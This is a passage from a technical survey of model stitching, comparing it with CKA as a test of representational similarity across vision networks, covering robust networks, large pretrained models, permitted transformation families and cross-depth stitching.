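CKA often disagreed with stitching in these experiments. It ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers when comparing the supervised and SimCLR networks on CIFAR-10. It fell as low as 0 between networks trained on 5,000 and 25,000 images, although the better-trained layers stitched into the weaker network with a negative penalty. Bansal and colleagues trust the stitching result, mainly because CKA counts coordinates that no later layer needs.

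Suppose a representation has 100 uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1, and someone appends 1,000 coordinates of pure random noise, also with variance 1. The CKA between the old representation and the new one is

$$\frac{100}{\sqrt{100}\,\sqrt{1100}} \approx 0.30,$$

although nothing useful has changed. A stitching layer can give the noise coordinates zero weight and recover the original exactly.

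Their other reasons are that stitching is asymmetric and has meaningful units. A symmetric score can show that the networks trained on 5,000 and 25,000 images are far apart, but not that one is better. However, a stitching result holds only for a particular task.

These are good reasons to use stitching to test whether one network can use another's features, but weaker reasons to believe the Anna Karenina picture. One advantage Bansal and colleagues claim for stitching is that its results fit the intuition that successful networks learn similar representations, but that is the claim being tested. The low CKA between the supervised and SimCLR networks may also reflect real differences. Bansal and colleagues call these differences superficial because they lie in directions irrelevant to the classification, but they could still matter for something other than CIFAR-10 labels.

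CKA can also overstate similarity. In the blog post *A better index of similarity*, Haydn Jones imagines one network that detects cats by their ears and another that detects them by their tails. The two features nearly always occur together in photographs, so CKA rates the networks as similar. Stitching on ordinary photographs could have the same problem, because a stitching layer could map the ear feature to the receiver's tail feature and the answer would nearly always be right.

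### Robust and ordinary networks

Adversarially robust networks make a good test case because independent evidence suggests that their representations are unusual. An attacker can make an ordinary classifier fail by changing an image too slightly for a person to notice. Adversarial training counters this by including such altered images in the training data. One can reconstruct a recognisable image from the last features of a robust network, but not from those of an ordinary one.

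Balogh and Jelasity (2023), in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, stitched robust and ordinary ResNet-18 networks at eight places, using CIFAR-10. When they trained the stitching layer for plain accuracy, every combination worked at all eight places, so robust and ordinary networks are alike by the usual test.

They then measured robust accuracy, meaning accuracy on images under attack. With an ordinary sender it vanished after the first few layers. But it also vanished in the first half when both networks were robust, and even when a robust network was stitched to itself. Two identical halves can't be incompatible, so the loss had to come from the stitching layer, which had traded robustness for accuracy. To remove this effect, Balogh and Jelasity trained the stitching layer adversarially as well:

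$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}\big(h_\theta(x), y\big) + \alpha \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(h_\theta(x+\delta), y\big)\Big].$$

Here $h_\theta$ is the stitched network, $\delta$ is the attacker's change to the image, $\epsilon$ limits the size of $\delta$, and $\alpha$ is the weight on attacked images.

Two robust networks could now be stitched together without losing plain accuracy or robustness, but a robust and an ordinary network generally could not. At the difficult cuts, training on attacked images alone ($\alpha = 1$) produced a network that put most images in a single class, which guarantees about 10% accuracy. Training on an even mixture of plain and attacked images ($\alpha = 0.5$) favoured plain accuracy and left robustness close to zero. The clear exception was that an ordinary network's last layers could replace those of a robust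 sender cut near its output. To a lesser extent, an ordinary network's first layers could also feed a robust receiver.

Balogh and Jelasity suspect that the last layers are interchangeable because any network has already grouped the images into one cluster per class by that point. They tested this with networks trained on CIFAR-10 and networks trained on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers that also has ten classes. When they trained the stitching layer on the sender's task, the last layers of an SVHN network could finish classifying CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. The stitching layer presumably only had to match ten clusters to ten outputs.

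Random layers can stitch well at the start of a network, and layers from another task can stitch well at the end, so a low stitching penalty is most informative in the middle. Balogh and Jelasity also find the largest difference between robust and ordinary representations there. Two networks can pass at every layer when the criterion is accuracy but fail in the middle when it is robust accuracy, so a claim that networks are alike must specify the criterion.

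Robust networks may nevertheless resemble one another more than ordinary ones do. In *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) addressed the ears-and-tails problem by altering the images. They took a picture of another class, such as a toucan, and adjusted it until a network's last hidden activations matched those for a cat. If the network recognises cats by their tails, this produces a toucan with a cat's tail but no cat's ears. Across nine ImageNet architectures, the average CKA was 0.67 on ordinary photographs and much lower on the altered ones. CKA rose as the networks became more robust. They concluded that robust networks tend toward a universal set of representations, which is an Anna Karenina claim restricted to robust networks.

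In *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) reached a similar result on CIFAR-10. After adversarial training, even different architectures shared many invariances, which are changes to the input that leave the representation the same. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) applied this idea to stitching. They fit the stitching layer on synthetic images that the sender represents almost exactly as it does real ones, then test on real images. With this method, robust and ordinary networks look less compatible than in the standard test, and pairs of robust networks are consistently the most similar.

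*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) repeated the comparison with four similarity measures and found limits to the restricted claim. On ImageNet, representations became more similar as robustness rose. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only one of the four measures showed a significant link for ordinary images. The networks' predictions for ordinary images also matched less often, on average, as robustness rose. Retraining the final classifiers brought the predictions closer together, so part of the disagreement arose after the layer that the similarity measures had compared.

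### Large pretrained vision models

The networks in the 2021 experiments were small by current standards, and each pair had learned from the same dataset or similar images. Mai and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 on models with less in common. DINOv2 learned from images alone, while SigLIP 2 learned from a different dataset of images paired with text. Both are transformers with 24 layers. With DINOv2 as the sender and SigLIP 2 as the receiver, the stitched network had the following accuracy on a satellite-image task.

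| Training of the stitching layer | Layer 2 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss only | 25.1% | 39.4% | 52.6% | 62.3% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| Match final features, then task loss | 51.7% | 59.8% | 61.1% | 68.0% | 72.0% | 71.8% |

For comparison, linear probes on the intact models reached 46.7% for DINOv2 and 53.5% for SigLIP 2. The standard method therefore failed badly at layer 2, although early cuts had been the easiest in the small networks. Mai and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training a map through many frozen layers. The results in the second row support this explanation, since the same two models did far better when the stitching layer was better initialized.

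Their stitching layer was also stronger than usual, with two layers and a nonlinearity between them. A linear one reached only 26.1% at layer 2, but came within about two points of the stronger one at layer 22. At layer 2, it is therefore harder to defend the premise that the stitching layer is too weak to do the network's computation itself.

To measure how much the added layer contributed, Mai and colleagues inserted the same kind of layer into each model on its own. At layer 14 this gave 59.7% for DINOv2 and 62.0% for SigLIP 2, against 68.0% for the stitch between them, so the extra capacity cannot explain the gap. They conclude that the two models have complementary strengths, which fits with the representations being compatible but not the same. If the representations at the cut were equivalent up to a simple map, the stitched model should have done about as well as the receiver stitched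 to itself, but it did clearly better.

Results with CLIP, an older image-and-text model and the weakest in this comparison, resemble the "more is better" experiments. Stronger senders worked well with CLIP's later layers. When CLIP was the sender, the stitched network performed better than CLIP but did not match the stronger receiver, perhaps because CLIP's early layers had discarded information the receiver needed.

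## Which transformations the stitching layer may perform

Whether a stitching experiment finds two models compatible depends on which maps the stitching layer may use. When Mai and colleagues stitched between DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 at an early cut, for example, a linear stitching layer did far worse than a nonlinear one. The test treats two representations as equivalent if they differ only by a map in the permitted family $\mathcal{T}$, so choosing $\mathcal{T}$ means choosing which differences to ignore. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, $\mathcal{T}$ consists of all permutations, so reordering the sender's units cannot change the stitching penalty.

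### From the identity to nonlinear maps

The table below lists families of maps, ordered roughly from strict to permissive. In each row, the sender has two activations, $a$ and $b$, which vary independently, and the receiver has the pair in the second column. Some map in that row's family reproduces the receiver's pair exactly, but no map in the previous row's family does.

| Family | Receiver's activations | What an exact match shows |
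|---|---|---|
| Identity | $(a,\ b)$ | The units agree in order and scale |
| Permutation | $(b,\ a)$ | Every unit has a counterpart somewhere in the layer |
| Permutation with positive rescaling | $(b,\ 2a)$ | Every unit has a counterpart, up to its scale |
| Orthogonal | $\left(\frac{a-b}{\sqrt2},\ \frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}\right)$ | Distances and angles between inputs agree |
| Low-rank (here rank 1) | $(a+b,\ a+b)$ | A few directions in the sender supply everything in the receiver |
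| Affine, at each position | $(a+b,\ b)$ | Each receiver unit is a weighted sum of sender units, plus a constant |
| Larger convolution kernel | $(b,\ a)$, where $a$ and $b$ are one channel at neighbouring positions | The weighted sums must also draw on nearby positions |
| Nonlinear | $\left(\sqrt{a^2+b^2},\ \text{angle of } (a,b)\right)$ | The sender has the information in some form |

These are matches between activations. A stitching layer trained on a task can succeed with a looser match, because it only has to make the network's final outputs correct.

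The families are not all nested. Doubling one unit changes distances, so the map to $(b, 2a)$ is outside the orthogonal family. The 45-degree rotation in the fourth row is outside the rescaling family because each new unit mixes two old ones. The rank-1 family doesn't even contain the identity. When one family contains another, the best map in the larger family is never worse than the best map in the smaller one. Almudévar and Ortega prove this for the accuracy with which one representation reconstructs another, and they also checked it on 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 vision networks. Affine maps were always more accurate than orthogonal maps with a common scale factor, which were always more accurate than purely orthogonal maps.

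Orthogonal maps suit questions about geometry. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) uses only these maps because a general linear map can absorb differences of scale and reshape the covariance, the pattern of how units vary together. Using CKA instead of stitching still involves an implicit choice of family, in effect orthogonal maps with a common scale. Almudévar and Ortega's score for that family accounted for 94% of the variance in CKA in fully connected networks.

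### Why shuffled pixels defeat a 1×1 convolution

CKA's tolerance of shuffled pixels follows from the same invariance. Flatten each image's grid of activations into one row of a matrix $B$, and let $P$ be the matrix that reorders the columns in the same way for every image. The shuffled representation is $BP$. Since $P$ is orthogonal, multiplying by it leaves the size of a matrix unchanged:

$$\|(BP)^{\top}A\|_F = \|P^{\top}B^{\top}A\|_F = \|B^{\top}A\|_F, \qquad \|(BP)^{\top}BP\|_F = \|P^{\top}B^{\top}BP\|_F = \|B^{\top}B\|_F.$$

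Every term in the CKA formula therefore keeps its value, and the CKA between a representation and its own shuffled copy is exactly 1.

If a single channel has the values $a$ and $b$ at two positions, a 1×1 convolution outputs $(ma + c,\ mb + c)$, and no fixed $m$ and $c$ turn this into $(b, a)$ for all $a$ and $b$. A kernel three positions wide with weights 1, 0 and 1 swaps the values if zeros surround the grid. On a realistic grid, a larger kernel can undo a small shift of the whole image but not an arbitrary shuffle, because it uses the same weights everywhere. Almudévar and Ortega leave convolutional networks out of their comparison with CKA because of this mismatch.

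Bansal and colleagues found that kernels of up to 9×9 barely improve on 1×1, which also suggests that separately trained ResNets keep corresponding features at corresponding places in the image. This is unsurprising for convolutional networks, which apply the same filters across the whole grid.

### The symmetries of a ReLU layer

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, use the network's nonlinearity to derive the smallest family of transformations that a fair test must allow. For ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, rescaling a unit by a positive number has the same effect before or after the nonlinearity, since $\text{ReLU}(cx) = c\,\text{ReLU}(x)$ for $c > 0$. The same is true of reordering the units.

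Rotations behave differently. A quarter turn sends $(0, 1)$ and $(0, 2)$ to $(-1, 0)$ and $(-2, 0)$, and ReLU then maps both to $(0, 0)$, so no later operation can distinguish them. Without the rotation, ReLU would have left the two vectors unchanged.

In general, for a nonlinearity $\sigma$, Godfrey and colleagues define the group

$$G_\sigma = \{A \text{ invertible} : \sigma \circ A = B \circ \sigma \text{ for some invertible } B\}.$$

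For ReLU, this group consists of the matrices $PD$, where $P$ is a permutation and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of positive scales. The map from $(3, 1)$ to $(1, 6)$ that repaired the two-unit example in the first section is one of them. For the sigmoid, an S-shaped nonlinearity, the group contains only the permutations. Without a nonlinearity, it contains every invertible matrix.

Applying such a matrix to a layer's weights and cancelling it in the next layer leaves the network's function unchanged. If the stitching layer could not perform these maps, a network could therefore fail the stitching test against a rewritten copy of itself. Godfrey and colleagues prove that a stitching layer restricted to the group can preserve accuracy exactly for such copies.

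One experiment compared random reordering and rescaling with random rotation in a five-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. After transforming one layer, the researchers froze everything up to that point and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs. Reordering and rescaling reduced accuracy much less than rotation did, as the theory predicts.

Separately trained networks are a harder case because they may differ by more than a symmetry. Godfrey and colleagues stitched 32 pairs of these networks, each with an accuracy of about 91.3%, at their four ReLU layers. An unrestricted 1×1 convolution nearly preserved the original accuracy. When the stitching layer was limited to permutations and positive rescaling, accuracy fell by less than about 10 percentage points at every layer except the third.

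Ten points is a substantial loss, because it would roughly double the error of a network that misclassifies 8.7% of images. But the restricted map did significantly better than the low-rank maps, even though for 64 channels it has only 64 adjustable scales, compared with 127 free parameters for a rank-1 matrix and 4,096 for a full one. Some of the loss may also come from the search, which may have missed a better ordering of the channels. There are too many orderings of 64 channels to try them all, so Godfrey and colleagues trained a matrix of non-negative weights whose rows and columns each sum to 1, then rounded it to a permutation. The result suggests that a one-to-one matching of units explains much of the difference between two such networks, but probably not all of it.

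The restriction hurts performance more in other architectures. Inside the residual blocks of a ResNet-20, it did worse than even a rank-1 map. It also gave large penalties in a vision transformer. Godfrey and colleagues expected this because the transformer's blocks do not end in a nonlinearity, so individual units have no special status at the cut.

With unrestricted linear maps, Godfrey and colleagues found higher penalties for cuts inside residual blocks than for cuts outside them, whereas Csiszárik and colleagues found very similar results for both. Differences in how they fitted the maps could explain this disagreement. Godfrey and colleagues used SGD and no bias, while Csiszárik and colleagues included a bias and used Adam, which they had found significantly better than SGD for this purpose.

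### When an affine match implies a match between units

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove that under certain conditions the strict and permissive tests must agree. Suppose affine maps turn one ReLU network's activations into another's exactly, at two adjacent layers, without merging distinct vectors. Then every unit the first network uses at the earlier layer matches a single unit in the second, up to scale. A unit counts as used if its input is positive for some examples and negative for others, and the next layer gives it a non-zero weight.

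The proof relies on creases, the lines along which ReLU's output bends. Suppose the sender's nonlinearity receives inputs $(a, b)$ and the receiver's receives the same pair rotated by 45 degrees. After ReLU, the sender's output bends along $a = 0$ and $b = 0$, while the receiver's bends along $a = b$ and $a = -b$. An affine map can't move or remove a crease, so the two networks can't match at the next layer if that layer depends on both creases.

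Yamins and Nayebi use this to derive a lower bound on the fraction of units that must match. If a layer has $d$ units, and no network of that design can reach the required loss on the task using fewer than $m$ units in that layer, then at least a fraction $m/d$ of the units must match. For example, if the layer has 64 units and the task requires 48 of them, at least three quarters of the units must match.

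This does not necessarily contradict the gap that Godfrey and colleagues measured, because their affine stitches preserved accuracy, whereas the theorem requires an exact match between activations at both layers. A second version of the theorem allows small errors, but a good stitch does not show that the errors are small. The gap is a reason to doubt that ordinary trained networks come close to meeting the theorem's conditions.

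### The form of a working map

Csiszárik and colleagues examined the fitted maps to learn how two representations are similar when stitching has shown them to be compatible. Affine maps between ResNet-20 networks, trained on the task loss, gave near-perfect relative accuracy. Relative accuracy was lowest, at 80%, when the networks were stitched after the first convolution.

This may be because the network's first layer has only 16 filters, while a 3 × 3 patch in three colours has 27 values. Two networks could therefore retain different parts of the patch, and no affine map can recover what the sender's filters discarded.

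Csiszárik and colleagues compared ResNets at one to four times the standard width and found that relative accuracy, already very high at the standard width, rose further in wider networks. A wider sender has more features from which to build each of the receiver's features. But stitching networks four times as wide takes a matrix with sixteen times as many entries, so some of the improvement may come from a more flexible map.

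For direct matching, they also tried restricting the map to be orthogonal. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution. If $A^{\top}B = USV^{\top}$ is a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into two orthogonal factors and a diagonal one, the best orthogonal map is $UV^{\top}$. At later layers, this map was as accurate as the unrestricted least-squares map, so the freedom to stretch and skew the activations did not help there.

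**Rank.** A rank-$k$ map passes only $k$ directions of the sender's activations to the receiver. In Tiny-10, a ten-layer convolutional network, Csiszárik and colleagues found that task-trained maps of rank 4, 8 and 16 did better than the best least-squares maps of the same rank. To see how this can happen, suppose two identical networks have activations $(\pm 10, \pm 1)$ and the class depends only on the sign of the second number. The best rank-1 least-squares map keeps the first number, which has most of the variance, so the receiver classifies at chance. A task-trained map keeps the second number, and accuracy doesn't drop. Variance is therefore a poor guide to which directions a network uses, which is also a problem for similarity measures that discard low-variance directions before comparing networks.

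**Sparsity.** To see how few connections the stitching layer needs, they penalized the absolute size of the matrix entries and set the smallest ones to zero. With direct matching, relative accuracy dropped drastically once about 80 to 90% of the entries were zero, but task loss matching still found usable maps at that sparsity. In a layer with 64 channels, 90% sparsity connects each receiver channel to about six sender channels on average, while a permutation connects it to one and is 98.4% zeros. So direct matching broke down well before the map became one-to-one. This is consistent with Godfrey and colleagues' finding that accuracy fell when the layer had to be a permutation.

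**Averaging.** Csiszárik and colleagues also trained several maps between the same two Tiny-10 layers from different random starts. They kept those with a relative accuracy of at least 80% and tested the mixtures

$$M_\lambda = \lambda M_1 + (1-\lambda) M_2, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

The mixtures worked about as well as the originals at most layers, but not at the first three. In the two-unit example from the first section, mixtures always work because the receiver uses only the difference between its units, and if two maps both get that difference right, so does their average. When later layers are nonlinear, the average of two working maps may fail. An early cut has more nonlinear layers after it, which may be why averaging failed at the first three layers. Since different matrices can work equally well, a large entry in one of them is weak evidence that two particular channels correspond.

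### Reconciling widths and grids

Networks with different architectures rarely produce activations of the same shape. An affine map can join layers of different widths by using a rectangular matrix, but stricter families such as permutations and orthogonal maps require layers of equal width. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) pairs a teacher network 4,096 units wide with a student 2,048 units wide, so it uses a learned linear map instead and penalizes large weights. It recommends keeping the map's capacity low because alignment should be "coordinate correction, not new learning".

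A semi-orthogonal matrix stays closer to the original idea. *Training-Free Cross-Architecture Merging for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses such matrices to combine the weights of different networks, and *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) uses them to carry the changes made by fine-tuning from one model to another. For activations written as rows, the condition on the matrix $R$ is

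$$RR^{\top} = I \ \text{ (narrow to wide)}, \qquad R^{\top}R = I \ \text{ (wide to narrow)}.$$

Under this constraint, a map from a narrow layer to a wider one preserves every distance, as when $(a, b)$ becomes $(a, b, 0)$. A map from a wide layer to a narrower one must discard directions, as when $(a, b)$ becomes $a$, so different inputs can become identical. Successful stitching is therefore much weaker evidence of shared geometry when the map goes from wide to narrow.

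When two layers have different grid sizes, the connection must also resize the grid. Csiszárik and colleagues shrank the sender's grid by max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each neighbourhood. They stitched only from larger grids to smaller ones because they considered it questionable to enlarge a grid without additional information. Max pooling is nonlinear, so the complete connection was not affine even though its trained part was linear. Interpolation, which Balogh and Jelasity used, keeps the connection linear. The transformation family therefore includes the resizing step as well as the matrix, and resizing can reduce accuracy by itself, as it did in Lenc and Vedaldi's experiments.

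For transformers, Mai and colleagues change the width of each token's vector but not the number of tokens, so both models must divide the image into the same number of tokens. Almudévar and Ortega never stitch a convolutional network to a fully connected one, so that a mismatch in structure is not mistaken for a difference in representation.

### Is there a line between aligning and computing?

A stitching layer must usually be simple, so that it aligns representations without computing anything new. The symmetry argument implies that a test should at least allow the maps that leave a network's function unchanged, but it is harder to justify a limit on which other maps to allow.

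Bansal and colleagues choose the family of transformations so that the stitched network has the same architecture as the networks it came from. A 1×1 convolution followed by a k×k convolution is equivalent to a single k×k convolution, so a 1×1 stitching layer can merge with the next layer. A 3×3 stitching layer would not meet this criterion, because merging it with a 3×3 layer gives a 5×5 one. In a ResNet, the criterion holds only approximately, because the shortcut around the next block has no weights to merge the stitching matrix into.

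Even a linear stitching layer can compute the class itself. Suppose that an image belongs to a class whenever $a + b$ is positive. The map from $(a, b)$ to $(a + b, 0)$ computes this sum, so if the receiver's output depends only on the sign of its first unit, the stitch succeeds regardless of how the receiver normally represents images. This is a real possibility near the output, where a network's own final classifier is an affine map. Conversely, the change to distance and angle in the table's last row is nonlinear but only re-expresses the same two numbers. Whether a map is linear therefore does not determine whether it aligns representations or computes something new.

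Almudévar and Ortega accept that there is no universal boundary between permitted and forbidden transformations. In their framework, similarity is relative to what a chosen family of predictors can extract, and the experimenter has to state that family. This is sensible, but it makes "these networks have compatible representations" an incomplete claim until someone specifies the permitted maps.

In practice, too, a more expressive stitching layer does not reliably score higher. Mai and colleagues compared a linear layer, a two-layer nonlinear one, and a version of the sender's next layer with small trainable changes. The third option is the most expressive and can also move information between tokens. With SigLIP 2 as the sender and DINOv2 as the receiver, the linear layer reached 56.4% at layer 6 and the nonlinear one 53.8%. At layer 22, the most expressive option reached 65.0%, against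 71.9% for the linear layer. A sufficiently wide nonlinear layer can reproduce any linear map, so its lower score at layer 6 probably reflects how well it trained or generalised. Mai and colleagues explain the most expressive option's weakness differently, suggesting that some mismatch with the receiver's usual activations may help combine the strengths of the two models.

The form of a stitching layer doesn't show whether it has learned the task, so it helps to control what the layer can learn from. Mai and colleagues fitted their nonlinear layer at layer 22 on 1.1 million general images, without labels, by matching the receiver's final features. They then trained only a linear classifier on top for each task. With DINOv2 as the sender, accuracy on satellite images was 53.8%, compared with 54.7% when they fitted the stitching layer on the satellite images themselves. On animal species it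 was 77.5%, compared with 77.3%. Because they fitted the stitching layer without labels from either task, it can't have learned the tasks from labels. This makes the result better evidence of alignment than the layer's simplicity would be. However, they ran this test at a late layer, where a linear stitching layer also worked well, and did not report it for layer 2, where the choice of transformation family mattered most.

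## Stitching between layers at different depths

Bansal and colleagues stitched only layers at the same depth. The low penalties they found could mean that corresponding layers hold similar representations, or that a receiver can use activations from almost any trained layer. Stitching every layer of the sender to every layer of the receiver can distinguish these explanations. If stitching measures similarity, the penalty should be lowest between corresponding layers and clearly higher between distant ones.

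In *Model Stitching*, a 2022 workshop paper, Adriano Hernandez, Rumen Dangovski, Peter Lu and Marin Soljacic spelled out this expectation. Let $s(i, j)$ be the accuracy when the sender's layer $i$ feeds the receiver in place of its layer $j$. They expected each sender layer $i$ to have one best counterpart $j^*(i)$, with a clear margin $\epsilon$ over the rest:

$$s(i, j) < s(i, j^*(i)) - \epsilon \quad \text{for every } j \neq j^*(i).$$

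They also expected no two sender layers to have the same counterpart. They reasoned that each layer discards some detail about the image, so distant layers should hold different information. For two networks with the same architecture, a grid of all the accuracies would then show high values along the diagonal and lower ones elsewhere. Lenc and Vedaldi's matrix for CNET had already departed from this pattern, because later layers could replace earlier ones.

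### Every pair of layers in sixteen ResNets

A standard ResNet has four stages. All the blocks in a stage produce activations of the same shape, and each later stage halves their height and width and doubles the number of channels. Hernandez and colleagues allowed one or two blocks per stage, which gives 16 architectures ranging from ResNet-10 to ResNet-18. They trained each one on CIFAR-10 to an accuracy above 90% and stitched all 256 ordered pairs. Within each pair, they joined every block of the sender to every block of the receiver, for more than 9,000 combinations in total.

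Many of these joins connected grids of different sizes. When the sender's grid was larger, the stitching layer was a convolution that merged each square of positions, such as 2 × 2 or 4 × 4, into one. When the sender's grid was smaller, the layer copied each position into a square of positions and then applied a 1 × 1 convolution. The stitching layer was trained on the task loss for four epochs.

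The high accuracies filled a triangle instead of a diagonal. If the sender has $I$ blocks and the receiver has $J$, accuracy was near 90% whenever

$$\frac{i}{I} \ge \frac{j}{J},$$

so a late layer could feed any earlier layer about as well as it could feed its counterpart. Stitches from early layers to late ones did worse.

The same triangle appeared between ResNet-18, which has 8 blocks, and ResNet-34, which has 16. For example, block 4 of ResNet-18 can replace block 7 of ResNet-34 because it is proportionally deeper (4/8 is more than 7/16). Hernandez and colleagues were perplexed that proportional depth mattered, but the reason may be simple. The stages end after blocks 2, 4, 6 and 8 in ResNet-18 and after blocks 3, 7, 13 and 16 in ResNet-34, so each stage ends at a similar proportional depth in both networks. A rule that the sender's layer must come from the same stage or a later one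 would produce almost the same triangle. In that case the pattern would depend on grid size at least as much as on depth.

Balogh and Jelasity also found high accuracy between distant layers when they trained stitching layers on the task loss in ten ResNet-18 networks. Within a single network, a layer was its own best match only 64% of the time. Between networks with different seeds, the best match was the corresponding layer 35% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing among eight blocks and 96% for CKA. These rates exaggerate the problem somewhat, because when most accuracies are near the maximum, tiny differences determine the best match. But if nearly every layer scores that high, a high score is poor evidence that two layers correspond.

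### What the random networks rule out

Hernandez and colleagues extended Bansal and colleagues' random-network control by stitching layers at different depths and testing random receivers as well as random senders. Accuracy was low except when a random sender's first layers fed an early layer of the receiver, or when a random receiver supplied only its last few layers.

The random receivers are more informative than the random senders about the surprising part of the triangle, where a trained sender has already done most of the processing. Accuracy was low when a trained sender's late layers fed a random receiver's early layers, so the stitching layer can't pass the answer through just any stack of layers. The receiver's training must contribute something, even if it only ensures that some early activations reliably lead to each class.

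### Why a late layer can feed an early one

**Late layers may still hold the detail that early layers held.** Their output can be large enough to do so. The last block of a standard ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 outputs 512 channels on a 4 × 4 grid, or 8,192 numbers, while the image has only 3,072. But the stitching layer could not have passed fine detail to an early layer. To fill a 32 × 32 grid, it copies each of the 16 positions into an 8 × 8 square and applies the same affine map everywhere, so the receiver gets 16 uniform squares. The receiver's own early activations vary from one position to the next with edges and textures. Since accuracy was still near 90%, the receiver evidently could classify the images without that variation.

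Hernandez and colleagues also used stitching layers to turn intermediate activations back into input images. Images reconstructed from deeper layers were less detailed. A more powerful decoder might recover more detail, so this doesn't prove that the detail is gone, but it doesn't support the idea that the stitches work by restoring it.

**Residual blocks may change their input so little that running them again is harmless.** A block computes $r(x) = x + f(x)$, a design that the textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) describes as biasing blocks towards the identity function. Running the block twice gives

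$$r(r(x)) = x + f(x) + f(x + f(x)),$$

which is close to $r(x)$ if $f$ is small. But skipping the block should then be equally harmless, because it changes the activations by only $f(x)$. This explanation therefore predicts that stitches will work in both directions, and they don't. It also has trouble with the first block of a new stage, which changes the shape of the activations and so cannot be close to the identity. CNET has no shortcuts at all, yet late-to-early stitches mostly worked there too.

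Small changes may still help within a stage. A direct test would run a block twice with no stitching layer in between, separately run the network without that block, and compare the two accuracies. Hernandez and colleagues report no such test.

**The sender may already have separated the classes, so that the receiver only has to keep them apart.** This accounts for the asymmetry best. Suppose that a late layer gathers the images into ten tight clusters with centres $c_1, \dots, c_{10}$. For each class $k$, pick any vector $v_k$ that the receiver's remaining layers assign to class $k$. Leaving the grid aside, there is almost always an affine map with

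$$T(c_k) = v_k \quad \text{for } k = 1, \dots, 10,$$

because ten points in a space of 512 dimensions are almost never so specially placed as to prevent it. The receiver then gives the right answer for every image near a centre. An early layer has not formed such clusters, and an affine map generally can't create them, so stitches from early layers to late ones fail.

Hernandez and colleagues accept that one would expect their results if networks discard information until only the class remains. *Functional alignment can mislead* shows that even clustered random noise can be stitched into trained image classifiers. Clusters are therefore enough for a stitch to succeed, although this does not show that a trained network's late layers contain only clusters.

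One way to separate this explanation from the preservation of detail is to use a receiver whose task requires distinctions that the sender never had to learn. An experiment by Bansal and colleagues is a partial test, because it stitched the networks only at matching depths. The sender was trained only to tell animals from objects, and the receiver sorts images into ten classes. The sender's later layers did worse in the receiver than its early ones, which suggests that they had lost some of the detail, or at least that an affine map could no longer recover it. A fuller test would also feed those later layers into the receiver's early layers.

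**The stitching layer may find inputs that the receiver classifies correctly but that don't resemble the ones it normally gets.** Hernandez and colleagues favour this explanation, which they call the hacking hypothesis. They suggest that the stitching layer might produce a generic, unrealistic set of features for each class, or something like an adversarial example. Hacking is compatible with the sender's activations being clustered by class, because the clusters explain what the sender supplies and leave open whether the vectors $v_k$ that the receiver gets are ordinary early activations or very strange ones.

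### The attempt to detect hacking

To test the hypothesis, Hernandez and colleagues trained a second set of stitching layers by direct matching, then measured the mean squared error between each layer's output and the receiver's own activations. If the task-trained layers were hacking the receiver, their error should have been many orders of magnitude larger than that of the directly matched layers.

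It was usually larger, but often not by much. The average ratio between the two errors over all pairs of layers ranged from less than 2 to about 1,000 across the four groups of results that Hernandez and colleagues list. In three groups, the average ratio was higher for corresponding layers than for all pairs together, which is the opposite of what one would expect if hacking occurred between distant layers. They acknowledged that they could not conclude from these numbers that hacking was likely.

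Mean squared error is a crude measure for this purpose. Some of the average errors were below 0.1 and others above 100,000, so a few layers with very large activations can dominate a group. It also weights every direction equally, although the receiver's own layers may be unable to produce a small change in one direction and may routinely produce a large change in another. Balogh and Jelasity later trained detectors to recognise out-of-distribution activations, and their results support the hacking hypothesis much more strongly.

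The directly matched stitching layers had low task accuracy even after 30 epochs, while the task-trained layers reached nearly 90% after four. This fits the view that the late-to-early stitches don't succeed by reproducing the receiver's activations. But direct matching was at a disadvantage in this comparison, because a layer that outputs uniform squares can't match a detailed early grid and because, as Hernandez and colleagues point out, direct matching has no information about which directions matter for the task.

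### Functional similarity after the triangle

Despite these results, Hernandez and colleagues defend functional similarity as a goal. They argue that if two representations are similar, one should be able to take the other's place, and stitching tests whether it can. Researchers understand tasks better than the geometry of activations, so a change in accuracy is easier to interpret than a distance between representations. They conclude that stitching "naively implemented" may not always measure similarity accurately, and they note that their results do not contradict those of Bansal and colleagues, who only stitched layers at the same depth.

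The defence is reasonable, but it shows a mismatch between their definition and their test. They want to measure whether networks use two representations for similar purposes. A network's first and last blocks clearly have different purposes, even if the last can replace the first.

Testing both directions closes part of this gap. Almudévar and Ortega argue that a robust functional comparison needs this because stitching is asymmetric. In the triangle, layer $i$ can feed layer $j$ when $i/I \ge j/J$, and the reverse stitch works when $j/J \ge i/I$. Both conditions hold only when the two layers are at the same proportional depth, so counting only pairs that stitch well both ways would recover something close to the expected diagonal. Lenc and Vedaldi make the same distinction between coverage, which is one-way, and equivalence, which is two-way. Success in both directions would not show that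 the stitches on the diagonal reproduce the receiver's activations, since a stitching layer trained on the task can find a shortcut there too.

### From very low layers to very high ones

The failures in the other half of the results grid also need explaining. Hernandez and colleagues note that enlarging a spatial grid by copying positions loses no information, whereas shrinking one does. But a ResNet's own layers shrink the grid by the same factor without losing the class information. As in CNET, the stitching layer lacks the nonlinear computation of the layers it skips. Comparing stitches that skip blocks within a stage, where the grid size stays the same, with stitches that cross stages would help separate the effect of shrinking the grid from that of the missing computation.

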